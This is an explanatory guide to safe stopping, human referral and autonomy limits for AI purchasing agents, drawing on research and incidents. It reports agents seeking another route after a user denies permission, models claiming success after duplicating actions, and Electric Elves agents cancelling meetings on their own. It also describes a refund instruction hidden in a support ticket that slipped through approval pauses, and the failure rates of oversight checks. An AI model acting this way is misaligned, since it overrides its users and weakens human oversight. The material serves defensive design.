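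The sequence matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues rule out compensating a step while something that depends on it exists or may still happen. If the agent refunded the card while its order was still on the way, the roaster could receive an order nobody had paid for. After a time-out at step three, the agent should therefore wait until it knows what happened to the order.

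Compensation also doesn't erase the original action. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. A follow-up email can correct an earlier one, but it can't make the roaster forget the first. If the compensating action fails, the repair system for online services in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) records the failure and alerts a human operator rather than trying to compensate for that failure.

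A supplier can prepare for this by classifying actions before the agent runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) divides them into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last class. The café's agent can easily release a reservation, but a refund may take days or cost a fee, and a sent email can't be undone. Few agent designs include a way to undo actions; *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

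Letting the model choose how to recover is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier framework, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out the inputs for compensating actions, because the model can invent them. Zhu and colleagues tested two models on simulated tasks in which the possible moves included looking up, waiting, retrying, compensating and handing over. The models reached a confirmed safe completion in 9 of 58 runs when they worked from the evidence alone, and in 30 of 58 when a planning program recommended each move.

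The researchers gave the planner a list of every possible outcome and delay, which a live agent would not have. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods with the same information each completed 28 of 37 tasks. A supplier probably gains more from writing down plain recovery rules than from building a clever planner.

### Where to enforce the stop

A developer can put the stop in the model's instructions, in the program that runs the agent, or in the service that receives its requests.

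Instructions make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. Li's tasks normally ended with a sentence asking the model to perform every action exactly once. When that sentence was removed, weaker and faster models created markedly more duplicates, while the strongest models did as well as before.

The program that runs the agent can attach keys, block retries, and withhold a request whatever the model produces. It can't recall a request that the roaster has already accepted, or prevent the network from delivering one request twice. Li tested an idealised program that had perfect information about requests still in progress, and with the original services it achieved exactly-once success in only 87% of episodes. Another program, which silently retried failed requests, cut the success rate from 72% to 50%.

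Only the receiving service can guarantee that a repeated order counts once. Li's success rate reached 99% when keys were available for every action and a program always attached them. The service can also check the agent's authority when it carries out the order, which stops the order if the company has since withdrawn permission. Zhu and colleagues note that if the roaster checks only when the order arrives, a later withdrawal has no effect on the order. However, the roaster's system has no information about the failed delivery booking or the freeze, and the café company doesn't control how that system works.

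The company therefore needs the program to stop new actions and the service to handle repeats. A well-written instruction is a useful extra.

### Stop functions that let actions through

Most developers rely on the stop functions in an agent framework, a ready-made package for running agents, instead of writing their own. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether three of these functions do what their names suggest in six frameworks: approval gates (which pause the agent until a person decides), cancellation, and deadlines. Nothing that needs approval should happen during a pause, a rejected action should never happen, resuming should not repeat an action, and nothing should happen after a cancellation or deadline.

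The tests used small programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval pause | Completed step ran again on resuming | Cancelled work finished anyway | Work finished after its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
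| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval gate before actions | No result | Yes | Yes, and the caller had to wait for it |

Suppose the café's agent asks the manager to approve an order of 1,040 euros and, in the same step, emails the roaster to arrange delivery. The approval gate pauses only its own branch of the program, so the email goes out while she is still reading the request, even if she then rejects the order. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch did. A LangGraph developer can avoid the failure by putting every consequential action after the approval request, though this makes the workflow slower.

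When LangGraph resumes, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so a card charge made earlier in that step happens twice. LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoid this by keeping a record of completed work.

Cancellation mostly failed when the action was running in a worker thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the main part. The framework reported that it had cancelled the run, but the thread kept running. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even without a worker thread.

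How often an approval gate fails depends on how often the model requests a consequential action together with something else. Khan ran four models in LangGraph on three tasks that tended to produce such combinations. Actions took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's model. Every combined request led to a failure, which was nearly inevitable because the test program put the approval request on one branch and the action on another.

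Khan also hid a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, a simple case of third-party interference. In 121 of 400 runs across four models, the model requested the refund alongside other actions, and each time the refund went out during the pause.

Less selective tasks produced fewer dangerous combinations. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, none of the 71 batches containing a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches. In five tasks that needed two independent actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Ordering coffee and emailing the cafés about it would be a similar task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently, but the failures in the table don't depend on the model.

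Khan found 13 public reports of such problems from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Five concerned parallel approvals, six concerned repeated steps and two concerned cancellation. The reports confirm that the problems occur outside the tests, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because there is no count of trouble-free runs and the search favoured the framework with the most public reports. None of the five reports on parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding.

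#### The repair and its cost

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every outside action before the agent performs it. It holds actions that need approval until someone decides, keeps rejected actions blocked, and also blocks repeated actions and everything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 LangGraph runs let an action through during the pause, and it prevented the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks.

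SoundGate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes, it added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per action and released all 20 legitimate actions. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, typically takes 7 to 11 milliseconds. The connecting code is 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript, but the developer must also find every tool that can affect the outside world and route it through SoundGate. A forgotten tool bypasses the gate unless the operating system blocks all other routes out. Khan demonstrated this kind of blocking on Linux. If SoundGate is down, the agent can't act.

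Khan also tested Temporal, a more robust engine that logs each completed step. It didn't repeat steps on resuming, but parallel actions still took effect during a pause, and some cancelled or overdue work still finished.

SoundGate also doesn't resolve an uncertain outcome. Its log records that it released the café's order, but not whether the roaster received it. SoundGate would block a second order, but someone would still have to check whether the first arrived. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so an independent trial of SoundGate would be valuable.

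### Resuming after a decision

Suppose the manager answers on Monday and tells the agent to finish Friday's purchase. (How long the agent should wait, and what it should do if nobody answers, belong with the design of the referral.)

The agent should first recheck everything the decision relied on, such as the price, stock, delivery address and payment status. Khan warns that a pause holds back actions but not planning, so other parts of the agent may have planned with outdated information. *Cordon* (2026), a system that treats an agent's work as a transaction, checks the action against the user's current intention, the agent's current authority and the current policy before releasing it. If the price has risen to 22 euros a bag, the total is now 440 euros and the agent needs a new decision.

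The price could still change between this check and the order. If the roaster accepts conditional requests, the agent can tell the roaster's system to place the order only if the price is still 20 euros.

The approval should cover one exact action. SoundGate ties each decision to a particular run and key, and a cryptographic code shows that the decision came from someone who holds the right secret. Khan allows developers to use a name such as "refund" plus an order number as the key, but an approval tied only to a name would remain valid if the order changed from 20 bags to 20 pallets. Khan's alternative computes the key from the action's full contents, so any change produces a different key and needs a new approval. For the café, the key should cover the product, unit, quantity, total, address and payment account, plus a purchase number so that the approval doesn't carry over to next week's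 identical order.

The agent must not repeat completed steps. It skips the reservation if that is still valid, and it skips the card charge. For step three, it looks for the order again:

- If the order exists, the agent goes on to book the delivery.
- If it doesn't and the original key is still valid, the agent sends the same request with the same key.
- If the key has expired, someone has to get the roaster's confirmation that no earlier request is pending before the agent sends a new one.

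Restoring an old checkpoint can undo these precautions. *Always-On Agents* warns of restarts that repeat irreversible actions or restore permission the agent has already used. If the agent crashes on Monday afternoon and reloads Friday's checkpoint, its memory has no record of Monday's order, and the manager's approval may look unused. The agent should therefore keep the log of completed actions and used approvals separate from the checkpoint and never roll the log back.

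### When stopping halfway is the worst option

Some tasks do more harm half-finished than finished or never started. Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which an agent removes an old configuration and then activates its replacement. If the agent stops between the two steps, neither configuration is in place. The café company would have the same problem if its agent cancelled the contract with one roaster and froze before signing with the next. Waiting on one uncertain step can also do damage elsewhere by using up time that another step needed.

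The agent should raise its doubts before the first step that it can't undo. Under the stopping rule from the previous section, the threshold for a possible mistake of 400 euros was 1.25%, and this still applies if the agent asks about the new contract before cancelling the old one. If a freeze between the two contracts would cost another 300 euros in lost sales, the referral costs 304 euros instead of 4 and the threshold rises to 95%, so a doubt that clearly justified a question at the start would no longer justify a freeze.

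*Cordon* holds back all external actions until it has validated the whole transaction, because after release it can only audit or compensate for them. The café company's agent can get some of the same benefit by reordering the purchase. It can check the unit of sale, address and total first, then reserve the stock and place a hold on the 400 euros, and charge the card only after the roaster has confirmed the order. A time-out at step three then leaves a reservation and a card hold, both of which normally lapse. The agent can also sign with the new roaster before cancelling the old one, if the company can afford a short overlap.

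Early checks can't catch failures that happen later, such as the time-out. The company should therefore decide in advance whether the agent will hold, finish or undo when a step fails after the point of no return. For example, if the roaster has confirmed the order but the usual courier's website is down, the agent could book a second courier that the manager has already approved. But if there are signs of interference, such as a changed delivery address, the company is better off with a half-finished order, because finishing the purchase could send the coffee to a stranger.

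## Reporting to the user and getting a decision

A referral often reaches someone who wasn't watching the agent and may be reading on a phone outside working hours. That person needs to know what the agent attempted, what has definitely happened, what is still uncertain, what would result from each choice, and how long the decision can wait.

Take the timed-out coffee order again, and suppose that the roaster's system can't recognise a repeated order. A bad referral would look like this:

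> Error 504: order submission failed. Retry? Yes / No

"Failed" is a guess, because the order may have gone through. The message also omits the 400 euros the company has already paid. Pressing "Yes" could buy another 20 bags, and pressing "No" could leave the company with a charge and no coffee. A busy manager will probably press "Yes" because it looks like the way to get the coffee.

A good referral is longer, but it saves the manager an investigation:

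> The coffee order is on hold because the agent doesn't know whether the roaster received it. The agent needs your decision by Monday, 12:00. It tried to order 20 bags at 20 euros each, 400 euros in total, for delivery to the usual address on Wednesday. The roaster reserved the bags on Friday at 17:02, and the card payment of 400 euros went through at 17:03. The website timed out at 17:04, just after the agent sent the order. The order history was empty at 17:05 and at 17:30, but a late order could still appear. You can (1) phone the roaster and ask whether it has the order, which the agent recommends; (2) wait while the agent checks the order history every hour (the cafés have enough coffee until Wednesday evening); (3) order again, but if the first order also arrives, the company will get 40 bags and pay 800 euros; or (4) cancel and ask for a refund after the roaster confirms that no order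 is pending. If nobody answers by Monday, 12:00, the deputy manager will receive this message. Until somebody decides, the agent will not order, pay or cancel anything.

The times and amounts should come from the program's log, not from the model, which may report success even after duplicating an action.

The choices should also make clear how much a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies them permission. If the manager rejects a second order from the roaster, the agent might buy 20 bags from a wholesaler instead. She may have wanted that, or she may have meant "buy no more coffee until I've made a phone call".

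### Evidence on what to include

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about actions an agent proposed, and half of those actions broke a restriction set by the user. In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. It asks to send a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice data.

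| What the volunteers saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

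Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the adjusted difference from the log could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. The consequence summary showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each format.

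The summary quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action from a trusted record, explained its combined effect in plain language, and linked that explanation to the supporting log entries. It didn't label the action a violation, so the volunteers still had to judge whether it was one. However, a summary can't warn a reviewer about violations the software misses. In a separate test, the monitoring program detected 89.2% of violations.

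*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

### Choosing the recipient and the channel

The referral should go to someone who has the authority to decide and can find out what the agent couldn't. For the timed-out order, that is the manager, who can phone the roaster. If the fault is in the agent, the agent's supplier should also get a copy. Every referral also needs a named deputy in case the manager is away.

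The right channel depends on how quickly the situation gets worse. The agent should text the user about an order that has already cost 400 euros, while a question about an unusually large order can wait in a list until morning. If the agent sees signs of interference, it should use a channel the intruder is unlikely to control. A stranger who changed the delivery address in the company's account may also be able to read the company's email and approve the agent's request.

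Batching ten questions into one morning message interrupts the manager once instead of ten times. This works as long as waiting overnight doesn't make any of the problems worse. Each question still needs its own answer, because an "approve all" button would turn ten decisions into one.

Saving every question for the end of a task is usually a mistake, because an early error can spoil the later steps. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their errors. One version of the agent asked for confirmation only at the end. The other also asked at intermediate points, chosen by a formula that minimises the expected time for checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Scheduled checks like these can also reveal mistakes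 that no trigger detects.

### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes without an answer, the agent can keep waiting, undo its work or pass the question to someone else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines three kinds of interruption that help separate these cases.

| Interruption | What the agent waits for | What happens when time runs out |
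|---|---|---|
| Pause | A condition, such as the end of a second check | The agent resumes (the time limit is optional) |
| Defer | A condition, up to a fixed deadline | The controlling program reassesses, and often pauses the agent or escalates |
| Escalate | A decision from a person, a more authorised agent or an outside process | The definition contains no deadline, so the agent keeps waiting |

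A pause with a time limit is dangerous for the coffee order, since the agent could resume on Saturday and order again because nobody had replied. Escalation avoids this, but it could leave the 400 euros unresolved indefinitely. The café company can combine the two safer kinds, deferral and escalation. The program defers for half an hour while the agent checks the order history, then escalates to the manager. If the manager doesn't answer by a set deadline, the question goes to the deputy.

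Krti Tallam's architecture is a design proposal, with no reported measurements of a deployed system. Tallam tested only the core decision program, with simulated versions of the agent and the systems around it. The program worked out agents' permissions correctly in 5,000 random trials and took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. These tests didn't measure how people respond to an escalation. Tallam lists how to design escalation requests as an open problem, and warns that requests with too little context lead to rubber-stamping.

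*SARC* (2026), another design for controlling agents, adds a default to escalation. If no operator can answer before an action becomes irreversible, the program treats the action as denied. This works well for an action the agent hasn't taken yet, such as a 1,040-euro order awaiting approval, but it can't settle the timed-out order, which may already exist. The safer default there is to send nothing new, keep checking and pass the question on. Undoing should be the default only if the user approved it in advance and nothing is still pending.

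Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, has a cruder default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version in which an automatic check blocks risky actions and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process. A purchasing agent would at least have to save its record before the process ended.

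The company can also limit the harm when nobody answers. For example, the manager could approve in advance an emergency purchase of five bags of coffee from a local shop. If nobody answers by Tuesday, the purchase keeps the cafés open, and at worst the company spends 100 euros on extra coffee.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A user can easily handle one stalled order, but a larger company may have many agents. Suppose a restaurant group's agents carry out 1,000 actions a day and 1% of these are mistaken. The triggers catch 90% of the mistakes but also flag 5% of the correct actions. The user then receives about 58 referrals a day, of which 9 (about 15%) concern mistakes and the rest concern correct actions. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about two hours.

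In general, if the agents perform *N* actions, a share *p* are mistaken, and the triggers flag a share *s* of the mistakes and a share *f* of the correct actions, then

number of referrals = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

and the share of referrals that are real is

*p* × *s* / [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Correct actions outnumber mistakes by 99 to 1 here, so *f* affects the user's workload far more than *s* does. Catching every mistake instead of 90% would add one referral a day. Flagging 1% of correct actions instead of 5% would remove about 40 referrals a day, leaving 19, nearly half of which would involve actual mistakes.

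As an agent improves, a smaller share of its referrals involve mistakes. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the triggers stay the same, the user still gets about 54 referrals a day, but only 8% of them involve a mistake.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more mistakes. The automatic check in Claude Code has two stages. A quick filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage re-examines what the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions let through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The table applies these rates to the restaurant group.

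| Triggers | Mistakes caught, out of 10 | Referrals a day | Share that are real | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90%, flag 5% of correct actions | 9 | 58 | 15% | 1 hour 57 minutes |
| Catch 90%, flag 1% of correct actions | 9 | 19 | 48% | 38 minutes |
| Claude Code's first stage alone | 9.3 | 93 | 10% | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| Both of Claude Code's stages | 8.3 | 12 | 68% | 25 minutes |

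The second stage would let one more mistake through each day and save the user more than two and a half hours. That is a good trade if a typical mistake costs 10 euros, but a terrible one if it costs 16,000. The rates are rough because Anthropic measured misses on only 52 real dangerous actions and false alarms on its own employees' work. Purchasing agents could have quite different rates.

### Whether people catch the mistakes they see

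Referring a mistaken action to the user helps only if the user recognises the mistake. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a reviewer who caught every mistake would still approve 99% of prompts if 1% of the actions were mistaken.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, an effect known as *approval fatigue*. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

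Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with its automatic check, so an independent repeat would help. The testers' own projects were also not at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. However, practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* describe a similar habit of clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better, rejecting 76% of forbidden actions when they saw the consequence summary. One likely reason is that half of the proposed actions were forbidden, so the volunteers had good reason to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A user for whom 15% of referrals are real problems falls between the two groups, so reducing false alarms may improve attention as well as save time.

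Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task, such as buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the out-of-task ones. When a model approved some of the routine actions and left ten for the user, the figure was 46.1%. A third group set rules beforehand for which kinds of action the assistant had to ask about. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them.

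Some of those approvals were probably deliberate, since a traveller may be glad of a lounge pass she didn't request. The third group's figure also leaves out actions its members had already banned or allowed, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Still, the study provides no evidence that seeing fewer prompts by itself makes people stricter.

The kind of question an agent asks may matter more than the number of questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must be taste, because people can dislike a plan that isn't dangerous. But a plan also shows the whole task at once, and a manager will find it easier to judge "buy 20 bags for 400 euros, for delivery on Wednesday" than five separate requests to click something.

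A referral procedure that asks too often can end up providing no protection, because many users turn prompts off when they become a nuisance. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent run without asking.

These results also affect the stopping rule, which was calculated for a manager who catches 80% of mistakes. If the manager catches only 13.6%, the agent should freeze over a possible duplicate order of 400 euros only when the chance of a mistake exceeds about 7%, instead of 1.25%. Asking a reviewer is less useful when the reviewer notices fewer mistakes, so the company should then rely more on fixed checks that block an action outright.

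A company can measure how much its reviewers notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The restaurant group could send a fake referral with a wrong total about once a week, set up so that approving it places no order. After a year it would have about 50 results, enough to tell an attentive reviewer from one who approves everything.

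### When many agents ask at once

A manager who needs two minutes per referral can answer 30 an hour. In the standard queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and varying handling times, the average wait is 8 minutes when 24 referrals arrive each hour, 18 minutes at 27 and 58 minutes at 29. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing. *SARC* uses a model of this type to argue that a company must choose its triggers and staffing together. If the expected wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action, the company needs more reviewers, different triggers or an outright block.

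Long queues may also make reviewers less thorough. A mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026) predicts that as the queue grows, reviewers check only the riskier drafts and let more of the others through unread.

The standard queueing model assumes that referrals arrive independently, but a shared failure can trigger them all at once. If a supplier's website goes down while 100 agents are ordering, the manager will need 3 hours and 20 minutes to answer all the referrals.

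Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

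SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled, that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, though the same car could be counted several times. The backup channel, Waymo's hotline for first responders, was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

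Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so outsiders can't judge whether more operators would have been enough.

Waymo has since created a triage system for urgent problems. It can also send instructions to the whole fleet during an outage, so that cars at dark traffic signals don't each have to send a request. The restaurant group could likewise combine referrals with the same cause into one message: "The supplier's website is down and 100 orders are on hold." One answer can keep all 100 on hold, but the agents still have to look up each order to find out whether it went through.

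A halt usually causes problems faster for a car than for a purchasing agent. A stopped car can block a street within seconds, and some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, according to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. A company can usually leave 100 frozen orders overnight, although some deliveries will be late and some money will be tied up. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park. The nearest equivalent for a purchasing agent is to freeze before it charges the card.

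## Setting limits on autonomy and widening them as the agent learns

A manager has time for only a limited number of referrals, so the company has to let the agent handle most orders alone. To do this, it needs the two layers of limits that Subirana and Bain proposed: an adjustable layer for daily use and a fixed outer layer.

Suppose the café company sets an adjustable limit of 1,000 euros per order and an outer limit of 2,500. The agent refers an order of 1,040 euros to the manager, who can approve it. It can't place an order for 2,600 euros, even if she approves it in a hurry. The company's owner can raise the outer limit, perhaps after opening more cafés, but should do so as a separate decision and not to get one stuck order through.

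The agent's record is a good basis for the adjustable limit, but the outer limit should depend on what the company can afford to lose. If a bill of 16,000 euros would ruin the company, a long run of sensible orders doesn't justify letting the agent spend that much.

### What to limit

An agent can do a lot of damage without spending any money. It could email every supplier or cancel a contract, so the obvious limit, a cap on spending, is not enough by itself.

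| What to limit | Starting setting | Wider setting | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1,000 euros per order | 1,500 euros per order | 2,500 euros per order and 5,000 in any 30 days |
| Kinds of action | Reorder the usual coffee | Choose a substitute at a similar price | No signing or cancelling of contracts |
| Counterparties | The usual roaster | Three roasters that the manager has approved | No payment to an unapproved seller |
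| Access rights | Read the order history and place orders | Change delivery dates | No access to bank details or to the agent's own limits |
| Time | Office hours, when the manager can answer | Any time | Permission ends after 12 months unless the owner renews it |
| Rate | One order a week | Two orders a week | Five orders a week |
| Reversibility | Only orders that the company can cancel free of charge | Final orders up to 400 euros | No final order above 1,000 euros |

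If the only limit were 1,000 euros per order, a faulty agent that placed one order a minute could spend 60,000 euros in an hour. The cap of 5,000 euros in any 30 days prevents this, however the agent splits its spending across orders.

Reversibility is especially important for a purchasing agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. However, almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and a model classified them. The non-profit Partnership on AI lists financial transactions and sent messages among irreversible actions, and a purchasing agent's main job is to make payments and send orders.

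### A limit that stopped nothing

A limit protects the company only if the agent can't act beyond it. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts in 2012 but still lost more than $460 million in a morning's trading error. These findings are from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

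Knight had installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once activated this function. The old function needed a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

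Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a 2-million-dollar limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to the router, so the positions reached about 6.65 billion dollars. Knight's monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

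Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Staff tried to fix the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the terms of the 2005 proposal, the system reported a problem but didn't freeze.

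Knight's router was conventional software that didn't learn, but a purchasing agent could have the same weakness. The program that releases the café's orders should check each one against the limits before sending it. It should also count orders that the roaster hasn't billed yet, to avoid a flaw the SEC found in Knight's position limits, which ignored outstanding orders. A prepaid card holding 5,000 euros adds a spending limit outside the agent's software, although it doesn't help if the roaster sells on credit.

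### Acting alone when confidence is high

In 1993, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of MIT described an early method for widening autonomy, in which agents learned office tasks by watching their users. The agent stored each situation together with what the user did. In a new situation, it looked for similar ones in its memory, predicted the user's action and calculated its confidence in the prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent suggested the action and waited for approval when its confidence was above the lower threshold, and acted alone when it was above the higher one. MIT Media Lab's *Issue 2*, an undated slide on controlling agents, likewise recommends letting users choose the degree of autonomy.

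Suppose the café's manager sets the thresholds at 60% and 90%. In the first weeks, the agent has too few examples and does nothing. After a month or two, it suggests 20 bags each Monday, and once it has seen enough similar Mondays, it orders them itself. Its autonomy widens as its confidence rises, without anyone changing the thresholds.

This works well for sorting email, where mistakes do little harm, but it has two weaknesses for purchases. First, the agent's confidence depends on how closely a situation resembles earlier ones, not on how much harm a mistake would do, unlike Horvitz's thresholds, described earlier. Second, the agent learns from every approval, including careless ones, so a manager who approves everything without reading it makes the agent more confident without checking its work.

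### What went wrong with the Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California found further problems when it gave its members software agents for everyday office work. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the system, Electric Elves. Each person had an agent named Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

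At first, whenever Friday had a decision to make, it asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers, it learned one set of rules for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to ask. Early tests were promising, but the researchers then noticed that when Friday had learned to ask and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues waited in the meeting room. They added a time-out, so that Friday acted alone after five minutes without an answer.

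The time-out improved matters, but the system still failed badly once it ran around the clock:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a time-out forced it to decide.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, after a time-out and another rule learned from too few examples.

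The time-out was a poor safeguard because it gave Friday control of the decisions it had learned to leave to the user. The 50 delays were a separate problem, since each one followed a learned rule correctly but nothing limited the total. A purchasing agent could similarly pay 30 euros for express delivery 50 times, spending 1,500 euros without any single payment coming near the limit.

Scerri and colleagues responded by having Friday plan a whole sequence of steps, which could include asking the user, taking control back, or postponing the meeting to gain time. They calculated the value of each sequence from the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of an answer by a given time, the harm caused by waiting, and the harm and benefit of postponing.

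A simplified example from the café company shows why this helps. Suppose the usual coffee is out of stock and somebody must choose a substitute. The manager's choice is worth 100 euros to the company on average, and she has a 60% chance of answering by noon. Waiting until then costs 10 euros. For another 15 euros, the roaster will hold the delivery until evening, which raises the total chance of an answer to 95%. If the agent buys nothing, the company loses the cost of waiting.

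| What the agent does | Expected value if its own choice is worth 40 euros | Expected value if its own choice costs the company 500 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at once | 40 | −500 |
| Asks, then chooses at noon | 66 | −150 |
| Asks, pays for more time, then chooses in the evening | 81 | 54 |
| Asks, pays for more time, then buys nothing | 79 | 79 |

For example, the 66 euros in the second row come from 0.6 × (100 − 10) + 0.4 × (40 − 10). Buying time is worth the 15 euros in both columns. Letting the agent choose in the evening gains the company only 2 euros if the agent is a fair judge of coffee, but costs it 25 if the agent is a bad one. Unless the company has good evidence about the agent's judgement, it shouldn't widen the agent's limits because a question went unanswered.

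The new version of Friday made thousands of such decisions over several months. Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible, although they were judging their own system and were among its users. People still wanted more control over some decisions, so the researchers added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require a particular action regardless of the calculation's result. These constraints are similar to the outer limit that Subirana and Bain proposed three years later.

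### How much experience justifies a wider limit

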